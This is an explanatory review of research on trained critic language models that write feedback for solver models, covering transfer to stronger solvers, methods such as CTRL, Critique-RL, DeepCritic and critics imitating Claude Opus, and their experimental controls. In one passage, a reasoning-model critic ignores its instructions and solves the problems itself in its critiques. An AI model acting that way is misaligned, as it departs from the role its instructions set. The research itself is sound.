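# Whether critic models trained with one language model can help other, stronger models

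## What is a trained critic, and what would count as transfer?

A critic is a language model trained to write feedback on the work of another language model, the solver, so that the solver can correct its work. Papers also call the solver a generator, actor, student, base model or agent, and some call the critic an advisor. A reward model, by contrast, returns only a number, which can rank answers but doesn't identify what the solver should fix.

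Researchers usually train a critic with a single solver. The critic can write feedback for any model that takes text as input, including models much stronger than its training solver. It is an open question whether that feedback still helps, and it is hard to test because a solver's score can rise for reasons unrelated to what the critic learned.

### One bug, one critique

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the exchange. The task is to write a Python function that checks whether every odd index of a list holds an odd number. Python counts from 0, so the odd indices are the second, fourth and sixth places, and so on. The solver's program is too strict because it also requires even numbers at the even indices. The critique describes this mistake, suggests checking only the numbers at odd indices, and ends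 with the verdict "Incorrect".

The list 1, 3, 5, 7 exposes the bug. The odd indices hold 3 and 7, so the right answer is True, but the solver's program finds a 1 at index 0 and returns False. A program revised according to the advice skips index 0 and returns True. Both versions return True on the list 2, 1, 4, 3, so testing with only that list would have missed the bug.

The loop consists of a draft, a critique, a revision and a test. In CTRL, the method of Xie and colleagues, the trained critic sees the task and the draft but no test results. The solver then uses its draft and the critique to write a new program. The loop can repeat until the critic's verdict is "Correct". A mistaken critique can do harm, because it may lead the solver to rewrite a program that worked.

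Feedback can also come at other times. Caddie, the method in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026), inserts feedback while an agent is partway through a task, and the agent continues from there. In some experiments in *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the solver receives advice before it has written anything.

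### Imitation and outcome reward

One way to train a critic is to have it imitate a stronger model. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on training tasks, paused them at regular intervals, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to critique the work so far. They then trained a small model to reproduce those critiques. Training maximises the average of log P(f | z), the log-probability that the small model assigns to Claude's critique f given the work so far, z.

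Nothing in that formula depends on what the solver does next. Gandhi and colleagues keep critiques from tasks that the agent went on to fail, on the grounds that success depends more on the agent than on the critic. (They add a later stage in which a judge model picks the best and worst of ten critiques, and the critic learns to prefer the better one. The judge looks at the guidance itself, so the solver's reaction stays out of this stage as well.)

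The other way is outcome reward, which scores a critique by whether the solver succeeds after reading it. The solver stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change, and only the critic learns. Let z now stand for a task together with a draft, and let p(z, c) be the probability that the solver's revision passes the tests after critique c. The critic gives each possible critique a probability Q(c | z). Xie and colleagues train it to maximise the expected success of the revision, which amounts to

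J = E[ Σ Q(c | z) · p(z, c) ],

where the sum runs over critiques and the expectation E averages over tasks and drafts. Suppose that the critic has only two things to write about the buggy program. After a specific critique the solver succeeds 80% of the time, and after a vague one 20%. A critic that picks between them evenly scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If it learns to write the specific critique nine times out of ten, it scores 0.74.

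In practice nobody knows p(z, c), so training has to sample it. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training models to do mathematics. Applied to a critic, it works on a group of critiques of the same draft. The solver revises the draft once after each critique, and each revision earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The advantage of critique i, the number that says how strongly to encourage or discourage it, is

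A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four critiques earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Polezhaev and colleagues use this population form of the standard deviation; the sample form would give ±0.87.) The update then makes the wording of critiques 1 and 4 more likely and that of critiques 2 and 3 less likely. It cannot identify which sentence in a critique led to its reward, so every token in the critique gets the same advantage. If all four revisions pass, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Polezhaev and colleagues discard such groups and sample new ones.

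These rewards are noisy. A good critique with p = 0.8 still gets a reward of 0 one time in five, because the solver sometimes fails to make a repair it is capable of making. Averaging the reward over N revisions reduces its variance to p(1 − p)/N but requires N times as many solver runs.

Some tasks, such as creative writing and research reports, have no tests. For these, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) takes the reward from a judge model. The judge rates whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the solver acted on the critique, and whether that aspect of the text improved.

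The objective poses a problem for transfer because training changes Q, but p depends on the solver. Given the same four critiques, a stronger solver may fix the program after any of them, however vague, so the rewards become 1, 1, 1, 1 and the advantages are all zero. A weaker solver may succeed only after critique 4, which spells out the change. The rewards then become 0, 0, 0, 1, and the advantage of critique 1 drops from +1 to −0.58 even though its text is the same.

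An outcome-trained critic depends on its training solver for both the drafts it practised on and the reactions to its advice. An imitation-trained critic depends on that solver only for the drafts. This is some reason to expect imitation-trained critics to transfer better to other solvers. But a critic that has never learned from any solver's reactions could also help every solver a little less, so the argument is largely inconclusive without experiments.

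### Why move a critic at all?

The developers of many of the strongest models sell access to them but keep the weights private, so a customer cannot retrain the solver. A critic doesn't need the solver's weights, because it works through text alone. Even outcome reward needs only the solver's answers, so one could in principle train a critic directly with the strong solver it is meant to help.

Training a critic directly with a strong model can be too expensive. In a modest example from Asawa and colleagues, 200 training examples, 20 passes over them and 8 pieces of advice per example require 32,000 calls to the solver. They estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, which is beyond their research budget, so they train the advisor with a cheap solver and then move it to an expensive one. The expense grows when the solver is an agent. For each training state,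 the method of Polezhaev and colleagues generates G critiques and runs N continuations for each, or G × N in total, and every continuation runs to the end of the task, with all its tool calls. The experimenters must also be able to restore the environment to exactly the same state before each run.

Transfer would also let developers use one critic with several successive solvers. They replace their models often, and a critic that helps only the model it was trained with needs retraining at every release.

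Xie and colleagues give a further reason, which is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. A critic that can usefully correct a stronger solver is a small working example of such supervision. Researchers call this setting weak-to-strong. It overlaps with transfer, but either can occur without the other. Training a small critic directly with a large solver is weak-to-strong but involves no transfer. If a critic is trained with a large solver and then used with a small one, it has transferred, but it isn't supervising anything stronger than its training solver.

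### How the new solver can differ

A change of size or ability is the simplest case, such as replacing a Qwen3 model that has 4 billion parameters with one that has 30 billion. Models from the same family share a developer and probably much of their training data, so they may make similar mistakes. But the more capable model makes fewer of them and can correctly apply advice that the smaller one would misapply. Size is only a rough guide to ability, since a recent small model can outperform an older large one.

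A solver from a different model family, say GPT instead of Qwen, has a different training history, so it may typically make different mistakes and respond differently to the same advice. The critic can still be paired with it, because critiques are ordinary text that any of these models can process.

Further training of the same model doesn't change its size or family, but it may remove the mistakes that the critic learned to catch. This matters most to people who train solver and critic together. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *No More Stale Feedback* to keep the critic's feedback from going stale. Kim and colleagues explain that feedback goes stale because the solver no longer needs some of the advice that helped an earlier version, and can now follow advice that used to be too hard.

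Experiments often change several of these things at once. When Xie and colleagues train a critic with a Qwen coding model and then pair it with GPT-4o, they change both model family and ability. If the critic then helped less, the comparison alone could not show which change was responsible.

### Gain, matched critic and retained share

The gain from a critic is the solver's score with the critic minus its score without one, in percentage points. It equals the share of all tasks that the revision fixes minus the share it breaks. Papers sometimes report relative improvements instead, which look larger. For example, a rise from 10% to 15% is a gain of 5 points but a relative improvement of 50%.

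A positive gain on an unseen solver, one not used to train the critic, shows that some of the benefit transferred. Measuring how much requires a matched critic, which is trained with the same solver it is tested on. The retained share is the transferred critic's gain divided by the matched critic's gain on the same solver. In the following invented example, critic A was trained with solver A and critic B with solver B.

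| Success rate (%) | No critic | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A (small) | 40 | 52 | 49 |
| Solver B (large) | 60 | 64 | 68 |

Critic A, trained with solver A, raises that solver's score by 12 points and solver B's by 4. Critic B, trained with solver B, raises solver B's score by 8, so critic A's retained share of the matched critic's gain is 4/8, or 50%. The two-thirds drop in critic A's gain, from 12 points to 4, also includes a difference between the solvers: 4 of the 8 points correspond to solver B being harder to help, even for a matched critic, and the other 4 to the mismatch. In the opposite direction, critic B raises solver A's score by 9 points, compared with 12 for the matched critic, a retained share of 75%.

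The comparison is fair only if the two critics differ only in their training solver. Kim and colleagues meet this condition by starting each critic from the same model and using the same training procedure and budget. The retained share is also unreliable when the matched gain is small. If a matched critic gains 1 point and the measurement is uncertain by 1 point, the share could be almost anything. It can exceed 100% if the transferred critic is better than the matched one, or fall below zero if the transferred critic makes results worse.

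A matched critic for a strong solver requires the expensive training that transfer is supposed to avoid. Asawa and colleagues expect that training directly with frontier models would work even better than transferring to them, but they leave it out because of the cost. Without that comparison, experiments can still show that a critic helps an unseen solver, but not how much better a critic trained for that solver would have done.

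### Which controls a transfer claim needs

The basic control is to run the unseen solver without a critic, on the same tasks and with the same settings, to check whether it would have scored as well alone. The baseline must come from that same solver, because comparing a strong model with a critic to a weak model without one shows little about whether the critic helped.

Another control replaces the trained critic with the same model before training. Any interruption might help a solver, for instance by breaking up a run of repeated commands, and a capable model may give decent advice without being trained as a critic. If the untrained critic does as well as the trained one, the training contributed nothing that transferred. Polezhaev et al. and Gandhi et al. both include this control.

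The experiment also needs a control in which the solver makes a second attempt without feedback, because the critique loop gives it an extra try. If a solver gets a task right 30% of the time and a test reveals whether either of two independent tries passed, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. That is a rise of 21 percentage points without any advice. If the second answer instead replaces the first and no test picks between them, an independent retry leaves the expected score at 30%. The control therefore matters most where tests decide when to stop.

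Several versions of this comparison exist, and they measure slightly different things. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) studies programs that models repair from test output. It involves no trained critic, but its design is well suited to testing one. One group of retries gets only the original task, another gets the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong, and a third gets the failed program and the actual test output. Comparing the groups separates the effects of a fresh try, of seeing the failed program, and of the information in the feedback. *DeFAb* (2026), a dataset for scientific reasoning, includes a plan for a simpler comparison in which both sides get one revision but only one gets feedback. Kim and colleagues add a critique written for a different example. It matches real feedback in style and length but has the wrong content, so it tests whether the particular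 advice matters.

An extra attempt can distort the retained share as well as the gain. If a second attempt without feedback would have raised the score of solver B in the table from 60% to 63%, critic A adds 1 point beyond the retry and the matched critic adds 5. The retained share of the feedback's own contribution is then 20%, compared with 50% from the raw figures.

*DeFAb* notes that giving both sides the same number of calls does not ensure that they use the same amount of computation, because one side may write much longer answers. A careful comparison therefore reports each side's token count alongside its score.

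## Do critics of single answers help stronger solvers?

Transfer is simplest to test on tasks where the solver writes one complete answer, reads a critique and revises. Small critics had helped much larger solvers in this setting before anyone studied transfer. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a critic with 770 million parameters to repair the outputs of GPT-3, a frozen model more than 200 times its size. The critic first learned to imitate example critiques. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on how closely GPT-3's revised output matched a reference answer.

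One of their tasks was to sort a list of words alphabetically, which GPT-3 did correctly 63.7% of the time without help. In the imitation stage, the critic learned from 40,000 examples, many with artificial mistakes such as a missing word. Its advice then lowered GPT-3's score to 38.9%. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the drop to the artificial mistakes, which did not resemble GPT-3's own. Training the critic further by reinforcement learning with GPT-3 itself raised the score to 66.1%. But GPT-3 reached 65.9% when the "critique" was always the fixed instruction "Improve the answer." On a test set of 1,000 lists, GPT-3 therefore sorted only about two more correctly with the trained critic than with the fixed instruction. The critic had a clearer advantage in planning everyday tasks. Its critiques brought GPT-3's plans closer to the reference plans than the fixed instruction did, though human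 critiques worked far better.

In RL4F, a weaker critic guides a stronger solver, but the critic was trained and tested with the same solver, GPT-3, so the results do not show whether its help transfers to other models. The alphabetical-list task suggests that transfer could fail, because a critic trained only on mistakes other than GPT-3's made the answers worse.

### Training a critic on code that runs

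In CTRL, Xie and colleagues start both the critic and the frozen training solver from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model with 32 billion parameters. They chose this size after trying untrained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in every pairing, with critics that could read the test results. The 7B critic lowered the 14B solver's score by 9% in relative terms and left the 32B solver's unchanged, while the 32B critic raised the 32B solver's score by 50%. Xie and colleagues concluded that critics less capable than their solvers usually make results worse. (One pairing goes against this: the 14B critic raised the 32B solver's score by 30%.)

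Training has two stages. In the first, the solver's draft runs in a sandbox, and the outcome determines a hint for the model that writes the critique:

- If the draft passes every test, the hint recommends short, positive feedback.
- If it fails every test, the hint recommends asking for a fresh start.
- If it passes only some tests, the hint gives a failing input with the expected and actual outputs.
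- If it crashes, the hint gives the faulty code and the error message.

The model must not mention the hint in its critique, and Xie and colleagues discard any critique that does. They then fine-tune the critic on the remaining critiques with the hints removed, so it learns to find from the code alone what the tests had revealed.

This stage made the critic better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, but its advice was no more useful. On CodeContests, a set of hard competitive programming problems, the solver alone solved 7.88%. One critique from either the untrained model or the fine-tuned critic raised that to 8.36%. With the fine-tuned critic, the solver repaired more programs, but it also rewrote and broke working programs, which made up 3.03% of all programs.

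The second stage uses GRPO with outcome reward and eight critiques per draft. Xie and colleagues had first tried PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict the reward, but that network's predictions were unstable. With four drafts per problem, 18,820 problems and two passes over the data, this implies about 1.2 million revisions.

After this stage, one critique raises the solver's share of correct programs from 7.88% to 11.76%. The solver repairs 4.73% of all programs and breaks only 0.85%. It also reaches 11.76% with an untrained critic that can see the test results, so training made up for not seeing them. Although the critic trained only on single rounds, the solver improves further to 14.18% after two critiques and 15.15% after three.

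### The same critic with GPT-4o

Xie and colleagues then paired the critic with GPT-4o, a solver the critic had not seen in training. The table gives GPT-4o's results on CodeContests, with repaired and broken programs as percentages of all problems.

| Source of critiques | Rounds | Solved | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.61 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 1 | 20.24 | 3.52 | 3.88 |
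| GPT-4o itself | 1 | 20.97 | 2.30 | 1.94 |
| CTRL critic | 1 | 23.03 | 4.97 | 2.55 |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 5 | 19.52 | 5.21 | 6.30 |
| GPT-4o itself | 5 | 20.61 | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| CTRL critic | 5 | 25.45 | 7.88 | 3.03 |

The trained critic's advice clearly transferred here. GPT-4o gained nothing from five rounds of its own critiques and lost a point with the untrained critic, so the gain came from the critic's training rather than from extra attempts.

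Xie and colleagues report relative gains after five rounds of 106.1% for the training solver and 23.5% for GPT-4o. Each percentage is relative to that model's own starting score, so neither is the share of the benefit that carries over to GPT-4o. The difference between the models is smaller in percentage points. The training solver rises from 7.88% to 16.24%, a gain of 8.36 points, and GPT-4o rises from 20.61% to 25.45%, a gain of 4.84 points. GPT-4o's gain is 58% of the training solver's in points but only 22% in relative terms, because GPT-4o starts from a higher score. Most of the shortfall in points comes from GPT-4o breaking more working programs. Over five rounds it breaks 3.03% of programs and the training solver breaks 0.85%, though GPT-4o also has more working programs to break.

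Little transferred on the two easier benchmarks. LiveCodeBench collects recent programming problems that models are unlikely to have seen in training. GPT-4o alone solves 32.32% of them, and one critique from the CTRL critic raises this to 33.39%. But the untrained critic raises it to 35.36%, so training made the critic less useful to GPT-4o on this benchmark. The solver used in training did better with the trained critic (33.21%) than with the untrained one (32.14%). This would be expected if the critic had adapted to that solver, but differences of one or two points are weak evidence.

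Slow programs may also have limited the gains. When the training solver followed the CTRL critic's advice on LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of its programs ran out of time, compared with 10.54% without a critic. The critic tends to recommend large rewrites, which can make programs longer and slower. Xie and colleagues do not report timeouts for GPT-4o. On MBPP+, a set of basic Python exercises, GPT-4o's score rises only from 77.67% to 77.83%.

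### A 7B critic for a 72B solver

Mathematics allows a similar test, since a program can check the final answer. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that outcome reward alone trained poor critics. When the reward was 1 for any correct final answer, the critic became too cautious, learning to protect correct drafts but getting little better at fixing wrong ones. When the reward favoured repairs, the critic became too aggressive and led the solver to change correct answers. In both cases the critic got better at recognising one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

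Xi and colleagues (ICLR 2026) therefore split the training into two stages. In stage one, the critic is rewarded only for a correct verdict on the draft, regardless of what the solver does next. Stage two rewards a correct revision, keeps a smaller reward for a correct verdict, and penalises the critic for drifting far from its stage-one version.

When the solver was built from the same 7B model, Qwen2.5-7B, the finished critic raised its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 45.74% to 58.40%. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions that the critic had not trained on, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 21.4%.

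In an appendix, Xi and colleagues pair the 7B critic with Qwen2.5-72B, a solver with ten times as many parameters. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, accuracy rises from 79.14% to 80.34%, a gain of about six problems. On TheoremQA it rises from 21.38% to 23.50%. They call the gains "less pronounced" than with smaller solvers. That is true of MATH, where the gain is about nine-tenths smaller, but on TheoremQA the 72B solver gains as much as the 7B solver did.

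The 72B solver has less room to improve on MATH, but this explains only part of the drop. As a share of the problems each solver had failed, the net gain was 23% for the 7B solver and 6% for the 72B solver. The two solvers may also differ in how readily they follow advice, because Xi and colleagues had fine-tuned the 7B solver on 12,000 examples of revision.

A version of CTRL, run on the same problems for comparison, used outcome reward without the separate training on verdicts. It gained 8.12 points with the 7B solver on MATH but only 0.26 with the 72B solver on MATH-500. The training on verdicts thus seems to have helped the critic transfer, although both methods' gains with the 72B solver are small.

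The other test in the appendix uses DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. This solver is the same size as the critic but much better at mathematics than the 7B solver above. Its accuracy rises from 84.60% to 86.60% on MATH-500 and from 21.63% to 30.38% on TheoremQA.

Most of the 8.75-point gain on TheoremQA, which looks like the paper's best transfer result, probably has little to do with the critic's skill. A critic trained only to imitate example critiques produced a gain of 8.13 points, though its verdicts on the drafts were right just 24.38% of the time. Calling every draft correct would have been right 21.63% of the time. With accuracy that low, the imitation-trained critic must have approved more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. The solver probably improved mainly because it had a second attempt. A run in which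 it revised without any critique would show whether this is true, but Xi and colleagues do not report one.

A second 7B critic did better with the 72B solver. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 long critiques and then rewarded it for correctly identifying the first wrong step in a solution. The reward did not use any solver's revisions. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 (the same 500 problems) before and after one round of critique and revision.

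| Solver | No critic | Untrained 7B critic | Trained 7B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0 | 72.2 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.0 | 76.2 | 82.0 |

The larger solver gained 5.0 points, compared with 3.2 for the smaller one. It corrected 7.0% of all answers and changed 2.0% from right to wrong, while the smaller solver corrected 4.6% and changed 1.4% from right to wrong. A more capable solver may make better use of a correct diagnosis. However, the larger solver, Qwen2.5-72B, also wrote the 4,500 critiques used to train the critic. The feedback it received was therefore partly its own analysis, and a 72B model from another developer might have gained less.

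Yang and colleagues also tried a reasoning model as the critic, and it brought the 72B solver to 83.4%. They report this result separately because the model often ignored its instructions and worked out the answer in its critique. A solver that copies an answer gets a higher score, but this is the critic solving the problem, and it stops working once problems are too hard for the critic. (CTRL's prompt forbids direct solutions.)

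Two other papers include stronger solvers, but their results give little evidence on whether written advice transfers. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained a 14B critic whose feedback raised the score of the solver it was trained with by 7.2 points on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. With larger solvers, they used the critic only to discard answers it judged wrong before a majority vote. This raised the score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, by 1.5 points with 32 answers per problem, but QwQ was never given the critiques. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, included an unseen 70B Llama model among their five test solvers, but their main results are averages over all five.

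### Weak critics without training

Some of the benefit in these experiments might come from any reasonable second opinion. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) took small models as released, with no critic training, and prompted them to criticise the answers of larger, frozen solvers. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticised answers from Phi-4 (14 billion), and Qwen3-1.7B criticised answers from Qwen3-8B.

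With one answer per problem, Phi-4 rose from 50.51% to 51.99% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 61.61% to 72.11% on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Qwen3-8B rose from 71.67% to 75.00% on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a gain of two problems. Qwen3-1.7B solves only 40.00% of these problems alone, so Qwen3-8B is clearly the stronger solver.

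Jin and colleagues also gave the solver up to 16 chances at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any final answer was right. Their comparison gives both sides the same number of final answers, but each answer with a critique takes the solver two calls, a draft and a revision. Eight critiqued answers therefore use as many solver calls as 16 plain ones, and comparing them is fairer:

| Success rate (%) | 16 plain answers | 8 answers revised after a critique |
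|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GPQA Diamond | 83.84 | 86.36 |
| Phi-4, IFEval | 77.82 | 88.05 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 86.67 | 85.00 |

By this count, the critic clearly helps only on IFEval. Plain answers score higher on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, critiqued answers score higher at this budget but lower at smaller ones. For example, four critiqued answers reach 77.27%, while eight plain answers reach 81.31%.

Even the IFEval gain may owe more to the revision than to the critique. Jin and colleagues reran the revisions with a deliberately bad critique for each problem, where possible one that had led the solver to spoil a correct answer. With 16 chances, Phi-4 still scored 87.99% on IFEval, compared with 90.76% for ordinary critiques and 77.82% for no critique. Being prompted to look again probably accounts for much of the gain when the solver can reread the instructions it must follow. On GPQA Diamond, the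 bad critiques removed the whole benefit, with a score of 83.33% compared with 83.84% for no critique. Jin and colleagues argue that a weak critic needs only to point the solver in a useful direction without misleading it. The GPQA Diamond result supports the second part of that condition.

The same paper later uses the weak model's critiques to train the strong model. One of those experiments does fine-tune the weak critic, but on ordinary instructions and responses, which improves its instruction following without giving it practice in writing critiques.

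### How much stronger were the solvers?

Some of the differences in ability are smaller than parameter counts suggest. The next table shows how well each solver and the model its critic was trained from perform alone, and how much the solver gains from one critique.

| Critic's starting model and solver | Benchmark | Critic's model alone (%) | Solver alone (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
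| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, GPT-4o (CTRL) | CodeContests | 7.88 | 20.61 | 2.42 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 30.54 | 32.32 | 1.07 |
| | MBPP+ | 77.83 | 77.67 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B (Critique-RL) | MATH | 45.74 | 79.14 | 1.20 |
| | TheoremQA | 19.4 | 21.38 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B (DeepCritic) | MATH500 | 74.00 | 77.00 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B (critic untrained) | AIME | 40.00 | 71.67 | 3.33 |

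(For Critique-RL on MATH, the 7B model's score is from the full test set and the 72B model's from the selection of 500.)

GPT-4o was much stronger than the critic's model only on CodeContests. It was less than two points ahead on LiveCodeBench and very slightly behind on MBPP+, so those results show at most that the critic can help a different solver. Model size can also be a misleading measure of the gap between critic and solver. The two 7B critics both advised Qwen2.5-72B, but one started from a model that was 3 points behind it on MATH problems and the other from a model that was 33 points behind. The gain was 5.00 points with the first critic and 1.20 with the second. The critics were also trained differently, so the gap in ability may not explain the difference, but the larger gain came from the easier test of weak-to-strong guidance.

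The CodeContests result is the best evidence that a trained critic can guide a much stronger solver. GPT-4o solves 2.6 times as many of those problems as the critic's model, and the experiment compares the trained critic with both an untrained critic and self-critique. The MATH result for Critique-RL also supports this, but the gain is only six problems in 500. The AIME result depends on two problems and an untrained critic. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the CodeContests result does not show that trained critics can guide today's best models.

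Calling a critic "weak" can also mislead, because a model can be worse than another at solving problems but better at finding errors. Yang and colleagues measured how well models locate the first mistake in a solution. Across their benchmarks, the trained 7B critic averaged 67.1 out of 100 and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 54.6. The 72B solver was therefore taking advice from a model that was better than it at finding errors. This is still useful for supervising stronger systems, since training a small model to check work may be easier than training it to do the work. But it doesn't show whether a critic can help a solver that is better at both solving problems and finding errors.

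None of these experiments includes a critic trained with the stronger solver, so it is unknown how much of such a critic's benefit a critic trained with a weaker model provides. Training one for GPT-4o with CTRL's settings would require paying for about 1.2 million revisions.

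## Do small critics help larger agents on multi-step tasks?

An agent is a solver that works in many steps. It runs a command or a search, reads the result and chooses what to do next. A critic can therefore read the history so far and intervene before the agent reaches an answer.

Gandhi and colleagues give an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The solver was trying to fix a bug and kept running the code, even though every attempt failed because of a missing module. At step 20, their trained critic identified the import as the cause and suggested working around it or just reading the source code. The solver submitted a correct fix at step 25.

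When a critic gives feedback during a task, the solver gets no second attempt, so retrying cannot explain a gain. But the critic has to judge unfinished work, where a step that looks useless may be gathering information. If the advice is bad, the solver has no finished draft to fall back on.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this risk. Let p be the share of tasks that the solver fails alone. Interventions turn a share r of those failures into successes, and a share d of the solver's successes into failures. The success rate then changes by

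p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of tasks alone. Interventions rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. (Some of the spoiling is chance, since a solver that succeeds once may fail on a rerun.) The break-even failure rate is 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, so the formula predicts a small gain of about 4.5 points. The gain on the full set of 202 tasks was 2.8 points. At the same two rates, a solver that failed only half its tasks would lose 22 points.

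In one study, the critic is a classifier with 0.6 billion parameters. When it predicts failure, the system either adds a generic warning or undoes the solver's last action. The predictions were accurate, yet on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, the solver MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%. GLM-4.7 lost at most 3.6 percentage points. When MiniMax-M2.1 was given a written explanation of the problem that it had generated itself, its score fell further, to 24.7%. Solvers evidently differ a great deal in how well they cope with interruption, so a critic might not transfer to another solver even when its advice is sound.

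### A critic that imitates Claude Opus 4.6

The solvers in *Steer, Don't Solve* are coding agents that work through a command line and have at most 150 steps. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the task, the history and its own earlier critiques. It checks for twelve kinds of error, such as repeating a step, misreading the problem or carrying on after the work is done. It then writes one or two sentences of guidance, without code or commands. After step 100, the critic is also instructed to recommend submitting soon.

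For the imitation stage, Gandhi and colleagues trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters on Opus's critiques of runs by two solvers, CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, on 500 tasks. The small critics learned Opus's error checks fairly well but not its guidance. In a sample of 132 critiques, a separate judge model rated 67% of Opus's guidance as both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small critic's. Another 53% of the small critic's guidance was correct but vague, and 18% was misleading.

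A second stage, which they could afford only for the 4B critic, was meant to close this gap. It uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, on pairs of critiques that Opus had judged. If f is the better critique of the work z and g the worse one, training maximises the average of

log σ( β · [ log( P(f | z) / P₀(f | z) ) − log( P(g | z) / P₀(g | z) ) ] ).

P is the probability that the critic currently gives to a critique, and P₀ is the probability it gave at the end of the imitation stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how sharply the objective responds to changes in these probabilities. The critic's score improves when the better critique becomes more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was at the end of the imitation stage.

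The main benchmark is SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. A solver resolves an issue if its change passes hidden tests for the bug and doesn't break any other behavior the tests cover. The 8B critic in the table was trained only with the imitation stage.

| Issues resolved (%) | No critic | Untrained 4B | Trained 4B | Trained 8B | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
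| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30B) | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 16.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 14.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 | 10.4 |

Every solver scores 4.2 to 18.0 points higher with the trained 4B critic than with its untrained version. The difference is largest for GPT-OSS-120B, which does worse with the untrained critic's advice than with no advice.

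GLM-4.7-Flash has the largest gain, but about half of it also appears with the untrained critic. Without a critic, this solver submitted a solution in only 36.0% of its runs. The untrained critic raised that to 70.4%, and the trained 8B critic to 83.4%. A plain reminder to submit before the steps run out might have produced some of this increase, but the experiment did not test one. Reminders cannot explain the gains of GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini, which already submitted in more than 95% of runs. GPT-OSS-120B instead got better at finding where to work, editing a relevant file in 75.8% of runs with the 4B critic, up from 57.4%.

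Only five of the six solvers are unseen, because Qwen3-Next supplied some of the runs used for training. This gave Qwen3-Next no obvious advantage. Four of the other five solvers gained more, and an 8B critic trained without those runs still improved Qwen3-Next's score by 3.6 points.

A more serious concern is that the training tasks came from the same software projects as the test issues, though not from the same issues. The critic may therefore have learned things about those projects that would help any solver. On 300 issues in languages other than Python, the 8B critic raised the scores of the two Qwen solvers by 2.0 points each, or six issues. This smaller gain may be due to unfamiliar code, but those issues are also much harder for both solvers.

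For each setting with a critic, the table shows the better of two results, one with critiques every five steps and one with critiques every ten. Each solver had only one run without a critic, so the comparison is biased towards the critics. The bias is slight for the best gains, since all six come from runs with critiques every five steps, and fixing that interval in advance would have produced the same figures. The smallest of the six, for Qwen3-32B, has a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 8.4 points.

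Opus was a much better critic than its students. Under the same instructions, it raised Qwen3-32B to 26.8% and Qwen3-Next to 38.2%, and the best small critic achieved about a third of Opus's gain. Counting both models, a task cost $0.17 to $0.27 with Opus as critic and $0.03 to $0.04 with the 8B critic. Adding the 8B critic to Qwen3-Next reduced the cost per task from $0.08 to $0.03 because Qwen3-Next finished in fewer steps.

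Intervention is safest when a solver usually fails on its own, as all six solvers do on these issues. If a solver fails 80% of its tasks, a critic helps on balance as long as d is less than four times r. A critic could do much more harm to a solver that already resolves most issues, but these experiments do not include such a solver.

### A critic that learns only from results

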